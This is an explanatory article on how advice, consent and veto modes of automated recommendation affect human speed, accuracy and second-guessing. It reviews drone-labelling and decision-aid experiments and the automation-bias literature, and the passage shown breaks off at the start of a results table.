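# Advice, consent and veto: how the form of an AI recommendation affects speed, accuracy and second-guessing

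## What are advice, consent and veto?

Advice, consent and veto are three ways for a machine to present a recommendation to a person. Under advice, the machine states an answer and the person enters their own decision, which may differ. Under consent, the machine prepares an answer or action and waits for the person to confirm it. Under veto, the machine goes ahead, and its action stands unless the person stops or reverses it. For example, a writing program gives advice when it shows a suggested spelling in the margin, and asks for consent when it offers to insert the correction with a single tap. Autocorrect gives the writer a veto, since it changes the word automatically but lets the writer undo the change.

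The recommender is the machine that makes the recommendations, whether a simple automated agent or an AI system. Its reliability is the share of cases in which it is right. The mode changes the work left to the person but does not affect how good the recommendations are, so the same recommender can give the same answers in all three modes.

Advice, consent and veto differ in who must act before a decision takes effect and in what happens if the person does nothing. Under advice, the person must make the decision, and nothing happens until they do. Under consent, the recommender supplies the decision, but it takes effect only when the person confirms it. Under veto, the recommender's decision takes effect unless the person blocks it. Advice and consent are similar because an unattended case waits under both, and the difference between them can be as small as who fills in a box on a screen.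 The step from consent to veto is larger because doing nothing now lets the decision through instead of holding it up.

### One photograph, four procedures

A drone photographs a parked vehicle, and somebody must label the vehicle as friend, enemy or neutral. In *Teammates Instead of Tools* (2022), a simulator experiment with soldiers as the targets, people did this job in every mode. The details of this example come from the experiment's screens. Each photograph becomes an entry in a list with two tabs, "urgent" and "solved".

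In the experiment's baseline, the manual condition, the person decides without a recommendation. The drone still finds the vehicle and takes the picture, and an entry appears under the urgent tab. The person opens it, looks at the photograph, picks one of the three labels and clicks to confirm. The entry then moves to the solved tab. An entry that nobody opens stays under the urgent tab without a label.

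Advice adds a line of text when the person opens the entry, such as "Maverick thinks this is a FRIENDLY" (Maverick is one of the drones). The person must still choose a label and confirm it, as before, so agreeing with the drone takes as many clicks as disagreeing.

Under consent, the message reads "Maverick marked this target as an ENEMY", and the menu already shows that label. A person who agrees only has to confirm, while one who disagrees must first pick another label, so disagreeing takes slightly more effort. The entry waits under the urgent tab either way.

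Under veto, the drone photographs the vehicle, labels it and confirms its own label. The entry goes straight to the solved tab, and the label stands unless the person changes it. To check it, the person can open the entry there and read the same kind of message as under consent, then change the label by picking a different one and clicking a button.

### The ten-level scale

These modes are usually ordered on a scale that comes from underwater robotics. Sheridan and Verplank (1978) presented it in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a review of how people remotely operate undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms. The scale has ten levels of automation, from a person who does everything to a machine that does everything. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) restated it for automation in general. The wording varies a little between versions. The levels below roughly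 follow the version in *Flight to the Future* (1997), a National Research Council report on air traffic control, which took it from a 1987 work by Sheridan.

| Level | What the computer does | Mode |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | Manual |
| 2 | Lists all the options | |
| 3 | Cuts the list to a few | |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Advice |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | Consent |
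| 6 | Allows a limited time for objection, then acts | Veto before the act |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | Veto after the act, if the person can also reverse it |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request | |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it so determines | |
| 10 | Decides and acts alone, ignoring the person | |

For example, the National Research Council says most people would probably want an alarm clock to operate at level 7 or higher, and a baby-sitting robot at level 1 or 2, if they wanted one at all.

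The 2000 restatement also divided a task into four stages (gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out) and let each stage have its own level of automation. This division is needed to describe the drone example, because the drone finds and photographs vehicles by itself in all four conditions, including the manual one, and only the labelling moves up the scale.

Some researchers consider such scales unscientific, according to the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), and object that they fix the division of labour in advance and treat people and machines as interchangeable. Defenders reply that the level can change during the work, and that a scale at least gives "semi-autonomous" a definite meaning. The defenders have the better case here, because comparing advice, consent and veto requires the scale only to state who acts and when. But two systems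 at level 5 can still differ in how long the person has to object, how the message is worded and how many clicks a correction takes.

### Management by consent and by exception

Aviation has its own names for the same distinction. In the NASA report *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation*, Billings (1991) uses "management by consent" for automation that pursues the goals a pilot has given it but needs approval before each new phase of flight or certain critical procedures. The first example Billings knew of was the Airbus A320, which would not start a programmed descent from cruising altitude until the pilot enabled it. Under "management by exception", the automation can fly the whole mission and does so unless the pilot objects. Flight computers of the time worked this way, and pilots stepped in mainly when air traffic control ordered a different path.

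Consent in the cockpit covers a bigger unit than one photograph. Once a pilot has enabled the descent, the automation adjusts pitch and thrust without further approval, and the pilot intervenes if something looks wrong. One system can thus require consent for its large steps and allow a veto over the small ones inside them. Billings liked consent because it keeps pilots aware of what the automation is about to do, but added that it must be informed and that nobody yet knew how to keep it from becoming perfunctory.

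Billings also considers a much looser sense of "consent", in which even a yaw damper (a device that steadies an aircraft against side-to-side swings of the nose) works by consent, since the pilot can disable it in older aircraft. Under the question about doing nothing, the off switch is a veto, because the damper runs if the pilot ignores it. The looser sense would mean that almost any machine with an off switch works by consent.

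Writers on AI often describe the person in a veto arrangement as "on the loop", meaning they supervise a system that acts by itself. The National Academies expect such arrangements where events move too fast for anyone to approve each action, such as in cybersecurity.

### Stopping an action and reversing it

At level 6, the machine announces an action and gives the person a limited time to veto it. The person has to notice the announcement, judge the action and object before the time runs out. If the limit is two seconds, they have little practical chance of doing so.

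Level 7, taken literally, includes no veto. The National Research Council points out that the operator at this level learns of the action but cannot influence the decision. Any right to reverse the action afterwards is the designers' addition to the scale, as in the drone experiment, where people could relabel entries under the solved tab.

The right to reverse a decision is useful only to the extent that the action can be undone. One click restores a label, but people in the experiment used the labels to choose a safe route for a supply convoy. On a real mission, a correction made after the convoy had left would come too late. In effect, the right to reverse a decision ends once somebody relies on it. A missile strike can't be undone at all, so only a veto beforehand is useful.

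The effort needed to override the system also matters. On the MD-11 airliner, according to Billings, a pilot could override the automatic protections by pushing harder on the controls. On the A320, a pilot could override some limits only by switching off parts of the flight control computers, which few would try in a hurry.

### Speed, accuracy and second-guessing

Researchers compare the modes on speed, accuracy and second-guessing. Each of these terms has at least two meanings, and a mode can do well in one sense and badly in another.

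Speed can mean the time a person takes over one decision, say from opening the photograph to clicking confirm, or it can mean throughput, the number of vehicles that the person and the drones together label in an hour. Under consent, the person handles every case, so their pace limits throughput. Under veto, a case can go through without anyone opening it, which leaves no decision time to measure, and throughput can rise even if people linger over the few cases they choose to check. The missions in *Teammates Instead of Tools* allowed five minutes for 24 photographs, or 12.5 seconds each for someone who labels them all and does nothing else.

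Accuracy can mean the final score or the share of the recommender's errors that the person catches. In the same missions, the drones mislabelled two of the 24 photographs, a reliability of about 92 percent. A person who approved every label would finish with 22 right and catch no errors. A person who caught both errors but also overturned three correct labels would finish with 21, a lower score despite catching more errors.

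The general relation is simple. Let r be the recommender's reliability, c the share of its wrong answers that the person puts right, and f the share of its right answers that the person spoils. Then:

final accuracy = r(1 − f) + (1 − r)c

When r is high, f affects the final score far more than c does. If 22 of 24 answers are right, spoiling 1% of the right ones cancels the gain from catching an extra 11% of the wrong ones. The final score alone can therefore hide poor checking, and counting only caught errors can leave out the right answers that suspicious people spoil.

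Second-guessing means doubting the recommender, whether or not it was right. People may recheck the work, redo it themselves, or override it, which means rejecting, changing or reversing what the recommender proposed or did. Researchers can ask people about their doubts or watch what they do. *Teammates Instead of Tools* did both, with trust ratings on a ten-point scale after each mission and a count of the extra photographs that people took by hand. Ratings depend on what people notice about their own attitudes. The photograph count records behaviour, but it also depends on spare time, since a person busy with labels has no attention left for the camera. People take extra photographs when they suspect that a drone has missed a target, whereas the modes differ in how the drone presents its label and would be expected to affect doubt about that label.

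Clicks have a similar problem. Under consent everybody has to open every entry to get it out of the urgent tab, so a click is a sign of checking only under veto, where people open an entry only if they want to check it.

### Automation bias and its two errors

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation without checking it enough. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) applies the term to AI systems and includes cases in which people side with the system despite contradictory information. A related term, complacency, refers to lax monitoring of automation. According to the review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), complacency occurs in both experts and beginners when other tasks compete for their attention, and simple practice does not overcome it.

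The same review found that automation bias leads to two kinds of error when the recommender is imperfect. An error of commission is taking a wrong action. For example, the drone marks a friendly vehicle as an enemy, and the person confirms the label although the photograph shows otherwise. An error of omission is failing to take a needed action. For example, the drone flies past an enemy vehicle without photographing it, and the person could have spotted the vehicle on the live video but was waiting for an alert.

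Under veto, a wrong label that stands because nobody checked it is better counted as an error of commission, even though the person did nothing, because the recommender took a wrong action and the person went along with it. Errors of omission are then the cases in which the recommender raised nothing. On that reading, the choice of mode affects errors of commission directly and errors of omission only indirectly. If the drone never photographed a vehicle, there is no entry to advise on, confirm or veto, but the mode can still affect how much time the person has to watch the video.

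Frequent agreement does not prove bias, because a careful person will agree most of the time with a drone that is right 22 times in 24. To find bias, researchers have to look at cases in which the recommender fails, or compare people who have a recommender with people who do not. The study *Automation* took the second approach, with the same tasks and events in both conditions. It traced errors of omission to the automated aid and ruled out a general tendency to slacken even without one. When the aid made no error, people who had it did modestly better than people who did not.

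## What happened when the same agents worked in all three modes?

In *Teammates Instead of Tools*, Summer Rebensky and colleagues had the same 41 people work with simulated drones in manual, advice, consent and veto modes. People correctly labelled about one more target per mission under consent and veto than under advice or manual, and they reported less stress and a lighter workload. Advice brought almost no gain over manual, and people rated it the least effective mode. But the accuracy score favours veto because the drones finish the labelling themselves in that mode, and the evidence about people's doubts is weak.

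### The missions

Participants worked at two screens. One showed a map with the drones' paths, the targets (soldiers) found so far and the list of entries waiting for a label. The other showed live video from four drones, each flying its own path over a desert settlement of houses and tents. At the end of each mission, the participant chose the convoy's route. Only one route was free of enemies, and the safe route changed from mission to mission.

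In every mission, the drones flew past two soldiers without photographing them. In the three modes where they offered labels, they also mislabeled two of the soldiers they did photograph. The mistakes rotated among the drones so that none looked worse than the others. A participant who spotted a missed soldier on the video could photograph him by hand. This created an entry that read "User has found something" and had no recommendation in any mode.

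The researchers told participants to expect the drones to be about 90% reliable. The interface marked the entries participants had already opened, which made it easier for them to keep track of what they had checked under veto.

Of the 49 people who completed the experiment, the researchers excluded two for weak English and six as outliers. The remaining 41 were 24 years old on average, and more than half had no experience with drones. Each flew one mission per mode, and the order rotated between people so that practice would not favour one mode. Beforehand, they spent about ten minutes on a slideshow explaining all the modes, then flew a three-minute practice mission in manual mode. Consent and veto did well even though nobody had practised them before the experimental missions.

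### Correct targets, stress and workload

| | Manual | Advice | Consent | Veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct targets | 84.27% | 85.00% | 89.10% | 88.54% |
| Stress (higher is worse) | 10.12 | 10.58 | 7.43 | 8.04 |
| Workload (higher is worse) | 61.17 | 60.78 | 54.04 | 52.56 |
| Rated effectiveness, from 1 to 5 | 3.7 | 3.3 | 4.1 | 3.7 |
| Wrong route chosen | 9.8% | 0% | 2.4% | 4.9% |

The stress and workload scores come from standard questionnaires that people filled in after each mission. A test of correct targets, stress and workload together gave p = 0.003 (F(9, 29) = 3.71), meaning that differences this large would turn up about three times in a thousand if the mode had no effect. Each measure also passed its own test:

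- correct targets: F(2.41, 89.15) = 5.59, p = 0.003, η² = 0.13
- workload: F(3, 111) = 5.08, p = 0.002, η² = 0.12
- stress: F(3, 111) = 9.79, p < 0.001, η² = 0.21

The effect size η² is roughly the share of the variation across each person's own missions that is associated with the mode. Judging by the numbers in brackets after each F, these tests covered 38 people, so three of the 41 probably lacked a score.

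Consent and veto each beat manual and advice on all three measures. Manual and advice did not differ significantly, and neither did consent and veto. For correct targets, the four significant differences had p-values from 0.001 (consent against manual) to 0.017 (veto against advice).

Some of these differences are less secure than others. Four conditions give six pairs to compare on each measure, and Rebensky and colleagues mention no correction for making that many comparisons. A strict correction would divide the usual significance threshold of 0.05 by six. All four workload differences would remain significant, but for correct targets and stress, only the difference between consent and manual would. The lighter workload is therefore the best-supported result, at about seven to nine points on a 100-point scale. The gain in correct targets is small by comparison, at 4.8 percentage points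 between manual and consent, or 1.2 targets out of 24.

### Wrong labels, missed soldiers and routes

Participants left a larger share of the drones' wrong labels uncorrected when the drones did more of the labelling. The share was smallest under advice, larger under consent and largest under veto. In their discussion, Rebensky and colleagues say that participants were best at correcting errors under consent, but their results support this only in comparison with veto.

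Participants found more of the missed soldiers under advice and consent than in manual, and they found the fewest under veto. This is surprising, because the drones did the labelling under veto and most participants said it helped them scan the video. The researchers suspect complacency. Participants may instead have spent the time they gained checking the drones' labels, since one said veto felt "rushed" because of the need to go back and confirm. Both explanations fit the scores, and a record of where participants were looking would help to choose between them.

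These counts deserve some caution. Each mission had only two wrong labels and two missed soldiers, so the 41 people together had 82 chances per mode to catch each kind of mistake. The researchers report no significance tests for either kind.

The route choices are even weaker evidence. Only seven of the 164 missions ended with a wrong route: four in manual, none under advice, one under consent and two under veto. The four people who chose wrongly in manual all chose correctly under advice, but if the two conditions were equally good, there would be a one in eight chance of four such changes all going the same way. People could also mislabel a soldier and still choose the right route. Ten enemies stood along the three unsafe routes, so one wrong label could seldom make an unsafe route look safe, although marking a friendly soldier as an enemy could make the safe route look dangerous. Rebensky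 and colleagues conclude that advice and consent keep people involved enough to make accurate battlefield decisions, but seven mistakes are too few to support that.

### The score of a person who does nothing

A participant who never touched the controls would score zero in manual, advice and consent, because every entry would stay unlabelled. Under veto, the drones would label all 24 photographs, 22 of them correctly, for a score of 91.7%. That is higher than participants' average score in any condition, including veto.

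The accuracy score therefore partly measures how much work was finished. Someone who has time for only 20 of the 24 photographs, and judges all 20 correctly, scores 83% in manual, advice or consent. Under veto, the drones' labels on the other four also count, so the same person scores between 92% and 100%, depending on how many of the two wrong labels are among those four. The researchers do not report how many entries people left unlabelled, so readers cannot separate unfinished work from wrong answers in the scores.

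The number of targets is also unclear. Rebensky and colleagues list 11 friendly, 10 enemy and 3 neutral targets per mission, which makes 24, but they also write that the drones found 24 of 26 targets.

The averages in the table suggest that the score was out of 24. If each person gets a whole number of targets right, only certain averages are possible. With 24 targets and 39 or 40 people, whole-number totals of correct labels can match all four averages to the second decimal. For example, 850 correct labels out of 960 give the 88.54% for veto. With 26 targets, no group of 38 to 41 people could produce the averages for manual, consent or veto.

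It remains unclear whether the 24 include the two soldiers that the drones missed, and the answer changes what the veto score means:

| What the 24 targets include | Correct if nobody intervenes | Average under veto | Net effect of the participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only soldiers the drones photographed | 22 (91.7%) | 21.25 (88.5%) | 0.75 fewer correct |
| 22 photographed soldiers and 2 missed ones | 20 (83.3%) | 21.25 (88.5%) | 1.25 more correct |

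The researchers say that the drones found 24 targets, which supports the top row. In that case, participants made the drones' labels slightly worse under veto, because they spoiled more right labels than they corrected wrong ones. The earlier formula for final accuracy implies that if they corrected one of the two wrong labels on average, they spoiled 1.75 of the 22 right ones, or 8%. If the bottom row is correct, participants improved on the drones' labels. So we can't tell from the published score whether human supervision helped or hurt under veto, although it does show that veto beat manual.

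### Why did consent beat advice?

Comparing advice with consent avoids the problem of unattended entries, since a person who does nothing scores zero under both. The drones were also equally reliable in both modes. Even so, people got an average of 21.4 out of 24 targets right under consent, compared with 20.4 under advice.

One possible explanation is that time was the main constraint and people got through more entries under consent. One participant said that the preselected label under consent "saved a lot of time and attention", while another called labelling under advice "time consuming".

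The other explanation is that the label in the menu drew people towards the drone's answer. The drones were right more often than people working without recommendations, who averaged about 20 out of 24. People who went along with the drones more often would score higher overall but also miss more of the drones' mistakes. People did correct fewer wrong labels under consent than under advice, which fits this explanation. Both explanations may be partly right. We would need to know how many entries people finished and how often they rejected a correct label to separate the two.

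Some of the difference could also come from the more tentative verb in the advice messages ("thinks" instead of "marked"), so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of confirming an answer instead of choosing one.

Advice hardly beat manual, which is just as odd. Someone who copied every suggestion in time would have labelled 22 photographs correctly, yet the average under advice was only 0.2 targets above manual. Participants' comments suggest that they did much of the work twice. One still checked every picture by hand, "so it still feels like manual". Workload ratings were almost the same in the two conditions, which is consistent with this.

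Participants rated advice below manual for effectiveness (p = 0.03) and well below consent (p < 0.001). No other pair differed significantly. The low ratings are harsh, given that advice matched manual on correct targets and stress and was the only condition without a wrong route. Participants may have been disappointed partly because they expected help but still had the same work to do.

Opinions of the other two modes varied. One participant called consent "the perfect balance of teamwork", but others still felt they had to review every picture. Many liked the more relaxed pace of veto, but some disliked losing control and would have preferred to confirm each label before it counted.

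### Did advice make people doubt the drones?

People's ratings of their trust in the drones did not differ significantly between the modes (F(3, 120) = 1.34, p = 0.262). The researchers also counted the photographs that people took by hand, as another sign of distrust. People took the most under advice, followed by consent, and the number differed significantly among the four modes (p = 0.039).

This result is borderline at best. The overall test, which covered the trust ratings and the photographs together, gave p = 0.06 (F(6, 35) = 2.24). That misses the usual threshold of 0.05, and many researchers would then not test the two measures separately. Rebensky and colleagues report the photograph result for readers willing to accept 0.06. The paper also seems to contain a misprint, because the published F of 2.68 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.05, while the published p-value and effect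 size both fit an F of about 2.87. The researchers report no comparisons between pairs of modes for the photographs, so it is uncertain whether advice differed from consent or manual.

Even a solid difference in the number of photographs would be hard to interpret, because people could take more of them out of alertness as easily as out of distrust. Taking photographs was part of doing the job well, since the drones missed two soldiers in each mission. People found more of those soldiers under advice and consent, the two modes in which they also took the most photographs.

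Spare time does not explain the pattern well either. The researchers suggest that people had more time for photographs under advice and consent than in manual. But people rated their workload under advice almost the same as in manual, and they took fewer photographs under veto, where they rated it lowest, than under advice. Extra doubt under advice would fit these figures, but the experiment does not establish it.

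The researchers removed six people as outliers, about one in eight of those otherwise eligible, because they had extreme trust ratings or extreme numbers of photographs. Removing them makes the averages steadier, but it may also have excluded the people who doubted the drones most or least.

The clearest signs of second-guessing are in the written comments, where many participants said they second-guessed themselves when a drone made a wrong suggestion. They doubted their own judgement as well as the drone's. The same people described consent as quicker and more accurate, although the drones were equally accurate in both modes. Rebensky and colleagues think that having to choose a label against the drone's suggestion made people dwell on the drone's reliability. They also suspect that the word "thinks" made people wonder why the drone thought so, which no mode explained. Both ideas are plausible,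 but the experiment did not test them.

In *A Qualitative Analysis of Trust Dynamics in Human-Agent Teams (HATs)*, Carmody, Ficke and colleagues (2022), an overlapping team, asked people how their trust changed as they moved between the same four modes, again in a surveillance task with four drones. Trust rose most when people went from advice to consent, which agrees with the complaints about advice. But it also rose when they went from veto to manual, so trust did not simply grow with the amount of work the drones did. In explaining these changes, people most often mentioned errors and false alarms they had noticed. This may explain why trust rose in manual mode, where the drones offered no labels and so made no labelling errors for people to notice.

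### Was consent faster?

Participants said consent was quicker, and its lighter workload is consistent with that. But Rebensky and colleagues report no decision times, so it is unclear whether accepting an answer takes less time than choosing one.

More automation does not always save time. Ruff and Calhoun (2013), in *Human Supervision of Multiple Autonomous Vehicles*, describe a simulation in which people planned routes for one or three drones at three levels of automation. These people took longer when automation was high because they spent time checking an imperfect aid's suggestions. Similarly, the participants who reviewed every picture under consent may have lost some of the time they saved on clicks.

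### Earlier drone experiments

Rebensky and colleagues consider their results similar to those of Ruff, Narayanan and Draper (2002), who had people control up to four simulated drones in manual, consent and veto modes. *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control*, a 2007 research review by Cummings, Bruni and colleagues, reports that consent gave the best performance, the most trust and the best situation awareness, meaning people's grasp of what was going on. When the system became less reliable, trust declined as the number of drones grew, but trust improved when people took an active part in decisions.

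The results of the two experiments match only in part. Ruff, Narayanan and Draper found that consent led to better overall performance than veto, whereas Rebensky and colleagues found the two nearly tied on correct targets, stress and workload. In the Rebensky experiment, consent did better only on mistakes caught and route choices, for which there are no significance tests. The Ruff experiment had no advice condition, so it can't show whether consent is better than advice.

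Ruff's group also had trouble repeating the advantage of consent in two further experiments (Ruff, Guilfoos and colleagues, 2004), reported in the conference volume *HPSAA II*, edited by Vincenzi. Participants checked whether the automation had marked the right targets in images, and accepted or rejected new routes for the drones. In the veto mode, the automation acted by itself unless participants vetoed the action within a time limit.

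In the first experiment, performance differed little between consent and veto and showed no consistent trend. People hardly used veto as its designers had intended. They answered most requests themselves before the time ran out, so for most decisions veto worked much like consent with a deadline. They took about 12 seconds per image in both modes.

The second experiment, with 16 participants and four drones, tested shorter deadlines of either 40 or 15 seconds per image. The automation handled 1% of the images by itself under the 40-second limit and 12.4% under the 15-second limit. Consent and veto again did not differ in general, but under the 15-second limit people worked faster with veto and rated their workload higher, perhaps because they wanted to answer before the automation could make a mistake.

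Rebensky and colleagues found the opposite, with veto producing the lowest workload of all. Differences in design could explain this. In the 2004 experiments, people had only seconds to veto an action before it happened. In the newer experiment, the drones had already entered their labels, and people could change them at any point in the mission. A veto may therefore reduce workload when people can review decisions at their own pace, but add pressure when each decision has a countdown.

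Workload may also matter. Cummings and colleagues warn that consent can overload people who control many vehicles, because every action needs an answer, and they cite experiments in which performance under consent fell sharply as workload rose. Rebensky and colleagues kept the workload fixed at four drones and 24 photographs in five minutes. At that pace, people could handle most of the entries themselves. With twice as many photographs, more entries would probably go unanswered under consent, while under veto the drones would still label them all.

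## Is it faster to choose an answer or to accept or reject one?

It depends on how reliable the recommender is. Mahoney and Houpt (2019), in *Effects of Decision Type and Aid Accuracy on User Performance*, timed students who either chose an answer with a recommendation in view (advice) or indicated whether they agreed with the recommendation (consent). When the recommender was right 95% of the time, students were about equally fast with advice and consent, and slightly more accurate with consent. When it was right 80% of the time, consent took about 150 milliseconds longer, on decisions that otherwise took about two thirds of a second.

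### Sorting bars with and without an aid

The students played quality inspectors in a factory. They saw long and short vertical bars, and had to select the short ones and reject the long ones. On hard tasks the lengths varied twice as much as on easy ones, which made long and short bars harder to tell apart. In eight of the ten conditions, an automated aid recommended an answer. In four of these, the students still selected or rejected the bar themselves. In the other four, they said only whether they agreed with the aid, which determined their answer because there were just two options. Mahoney and Houpt equate the two procedures with levels 4 and 5 of the ten-level scale.

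Each student worked through about 120 bars in each of the ten conditions. Mahoney and Houpt analysed 44 of the 47 students, leaving out three who got fewer than 70% of the bars right. The times below are medians.

| How students answered | Time, easy | Time, hard | Correct, easy | Correct, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No aid | 639 ms | 652 ms | 84.8% | 75.8% |
| Select, 95% aid | 669 ms | 693 ms | 91.4% | 86.5% |
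| Agree or disagree, 95% aid | 657 ms | 657 ms | 93.0% | 89.3% |
| Select, 80% aid | 657 ms | 692 ms | 85.3% | 78.7% |
| Agree or disagree, 80% aid | 811 ms | 834 ms | 82.7% | 77.5% |

The most secure result is that, with the weaker aid, agreeing or disagreeing was slower than selecting. On easy tasks, the 95% confidence interval was 741 to 880 ms for agreeing or disagreeing and 621 to 694 ms for selecting. The intervals for hard tasks don't overlap either. With the better aid, agreeing or disagreeing was 12 ms faster than selecting on easy tasks and 36 ms faster on hard ones, but its confidence interval on easy tasks was wide, from 584 to 730 ms. So the better aid removed the slowdown, but it's uncertain whether it made agreeing or disagreeing any faster than selecting.

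The differences in accuracy are small, between one and three percentage points. Compared with choosing an answer, agreeing or disagreeing raised accuracy with the more reliable aid and lowered it with the less reliable one, and this reversal was statistically significant (z = 6.4, p < 0.001). Two levels of reliability are too few to locate the level at which one format overtakes the other. A straight line between them would put it at 92% to 94% reliability for speed and 85% to 89% for accuracy, but there is no particular reason to expect the relationship to be linear.

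A student who always agreed with the better aid would have scored 95%, higher than the average in any condition. Mahoney and Houpt give that aid's accuracy as 95% in their method section but 92% in their discussion. With either figure, most of the students' checking of the better aid's recommendations did not make them more accurate. Checking was more worthwhile with the weaker aid, which was 80% accurate, since students scored above 80% on easy tasks in both modes.

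The aids also saved no time. Students were fastest without one, although they made more mistakes on hard tasks. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, found something similar when people sorted shapes into circles and ellipses with an aid's suggestion above each shape. They compared whole distributions of response times by means of a ratio:

C(t) = ln F(t) without the aid / ln F(t) with the aid

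F(t) is the share of responses that people have made by time t. If people have made 50% of their responses by 600 ms without an aid and 60% with one, the ratio at 600 ms is 1.36. A ratio above 1 means that the aid speeds people up. In the first experiment, with 32 people in the analysis, the ratio did not differ reliably from 1 when the aid's suggestion was right. When the suggestion was wrong, the ratio fell below 1 on easy tasks.

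This evidence is weaker because Zhang and colleagues excluded four people who got fewer than half of the difficult shapes right when the more reliable aid was wrong. They took the low scores as a sign that these people were not engaged in the task. But people who save time by copying the aid would also score low on these shapes, so the exclusion may have removed some of those who did get faster.

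### Why the abstract favours selection

Mahoney and Houpt conclude that users do better by agreeing or disagreeing when the aid is accurate, and by selecting an answer directly when it is less accurate. They state this only in their discussion. Their abstract reports that students were faster and more accurate with direct selection. It mentions that the type of decision interacted with the aid's accuracy, but not that the result reverses.

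Selecting an answer was faster on average than agreeing or disagreeing with one. The four medians for selecting average 678 ms, and the four for agreeing or disagreeing average 740 ms. The whole difference comes from the conditions with the weaker aid.

Averaging can't explain the statement about accuracy, because students got 85.5% right on average when they selected and 85.6% when they agreed or disagreed. The explanation seems to lie in the regression. Leaving out task difficulty, its coefficients give this change in the log-odds of a correct answer (the logarithm of the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong):

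change = −0.13 D + 0.58 H + 0.38 D × H

D is 1 if the student agrees or disagrees and 0 if the student selects. H is 1 for the better aid and 0 for the weaker one. Switching from selecting to agreeing lowers the log-odds by 0.13 with the weaker aid and raises them by 0.25 (−0.13 + 0.38) with the better one. Mahoney and Houpt do not state this coding, but converting the table's percentages into log-odds gives nearly the same values. The coefficient of −0.13 therefore applies only to the weaker aid, although the abstract presents it as a general result. Someone who read only the abstract would choose selection for a 95% aid, where it had no advantage.

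### Forming an answer, then comparing it

Mahoney and Houpt expected consent to be slower because it can require two decisions. A student who selects an answer decides that the bar is short and presses the key. A student who judges a recommendation also has to decide whether the bar is short, then compare that answer with the aid's before agreeing or disagreeing. If the two steps happen one after the other, the comparison adds time, which would explain the extra 150 ms with the weaker aid.

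However, people can skip the first step. Someone who trusts the aid can agree without judging the bar, and with the better aid they would be right 95% of the time. The response times suggest that some students did this. With the better aid, the distribution of times for correct answers had two peaks. Some students agreed very quickly whatever the aid recommended, while others took about as long as people did when selecting an answer. When people selected an answer, there was only one peak. With the weaker aid, a second peak was not obvious, though Mahoney and Houpt say this needs further analysis.

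The median of 657 ms therefore combines two ways of working and may not be typical of either. This mixture would also explain why the confidence interval for easy tasks is 146 ms wide, compared with 57 ms when students selected an answer with the same aid. Mahoney and Houpt do not report how many students worked in each way.

The results from the students who did evaluate the bars don't fit the two-step account. If a comparison takes 150 ms, these students should have been noticeably slower than people who selected an answer, but they weren't. Perhaps they checked less thoroughly because the aid was nearly always right.

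Another possibility is that the aid's mistakes caused the delay. Under consent, the correct response is "disagree" whenever the aid is wrong, which happened on 20% of trials with the weaker aid and 5% with the better one. "Disagree" was therefore the less common response, and may have taken longer to give. Separate times for right and wrong recommendations would help decide between these explanations, but the published medians combine them.

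People also may not stick to one strategy. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work by Kneeland and others in which people generally dealt with the aid and the raw information one after the other, and seemed to switch between the two from trial to trial.

A short decision time under consent may therefore mean that the recommendation made the judgement easier, or that the person made no judgement at all. People overlook bad proposals in more realistic work too.

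The result for the better aid fits the drone experiment, where people also scored higher under consent than under advice. But a 150 ms delay would have made little difference there, because opening an entry and using a menu takes much longer.

### A race between two answers

A slow response can mean that a person finds the decision harder or that they are being more careful. To separate the two, Mahoney and Houpt used the linear ballistic accumulator, a model that Brown and Heathcote (2008) introduced in *The simplest complete model of choice response time*. It treats a decision as a race:

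1. Each possible answer has its own running total of evidence, which starts at a random level k between 0 and A.
2. The total grows at a steady rate d, which varies from one decision to the next around an average v, the drift rate.
3. The first total to reach the boundary b determines the answer.
4. The response time also includes t₀, the time a person needs to take in the image and press a key.

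The winning answer therefore takes this long:

time = t₀ + (b − k) / d

People can choose the wrong answer if its total happens to start high or grow fast. A higher drift rate for the correct answer makes people faster and more accurate. A higher boundary makes them slower but more accurate, because a high starting total matters less. Researchers therefore interpret the boundary as a measure of caution.

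Mahoney and Houpt let both the drift rate and the boundary differ between the ten conditions, which fitted the data much better than varying only one. The drift rates below are for the correct answer, and the wrong answer's rate is 1 minus this.

| How students answered | Drift, easy | Boundary, easy | Drift, hard | Boundary, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No aid | 0.70 | 739 | 0.64 | 726 |
| Select, 95% aid | 0.79 | 803 | 0.72 | 784 |
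| Agree or disagree, 95% aid | 0.76 | 689 | 0.73 | 676 |
| Select, 80% aid | 0.71 | 755 | 0.66 | 756 |
| Agree or disagree, 80% aid | 0.66 | 799 | 0.63 | 786 |

When students agreed or disagreed on easy tasks, the drift rate was 0.76 and the boundary 689 with the better aid, compared with 0.66 and 799 with the weaker one. The fitted A was 488, so the average starting level was 244. From that level, at the average drift rate, the correct answer would reach the boundary in (689 − 244) / 0.76 = 586 ms with the better aid and (799 − 244) / 0.66 = 841 ms with the weaker one. The lower drift rate alone would add 89 ms, and the higher boundary alone 145 ms. These calculations leave out random variation and the competing answer, so they do not predict the medians, but they suggest that, in this fit, greater caution added more to the delay than slower evidence accumulation did.

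When people selected an answer, the boundary moved in the opposite direction and rose from 755 with the weaker aid to 803 with the better one. Mahoney and Houpt had expected people to be less cautious with a more accurate aid, but this happened only when people agreed or disagreed with its recommendation.

The fitted values need careful interpretation because the fit treats all 44 students as one person. With the better aid, the low boundary could be an average of students who agreed without looking and students who were as careful as ever. The fitted t₀ is also practically zero, which is implausible because seeing a bar and pressing a key takes time. The other fitted values must include some of that time.

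### Why wrong advice slows people down

*Inhibitory cognitive control allows automated advice to improve accuracy while minimizing misuse* (Strickland, Heathcote and colleagues, 2021) applied the same model to air traffic control. Participants watched two aircraft approach an intersection and had eight seconds to decide whether they would pass too close to each other. They pressed one key for "conflict" and another for "non-conflict". In half of the experiment, a recommendation appeared under each aircraft's flight details. The experiment tested only advice, so it can't show whether consent would have been faster.

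The experiment had only 24 participants, but each made 2,400 decisions over two days, enough to fit the model to each person. The aid was right 90% of the time, about the same as people working alone (89%).

| | Correct | Average time for correct answers |
|---|---|---|
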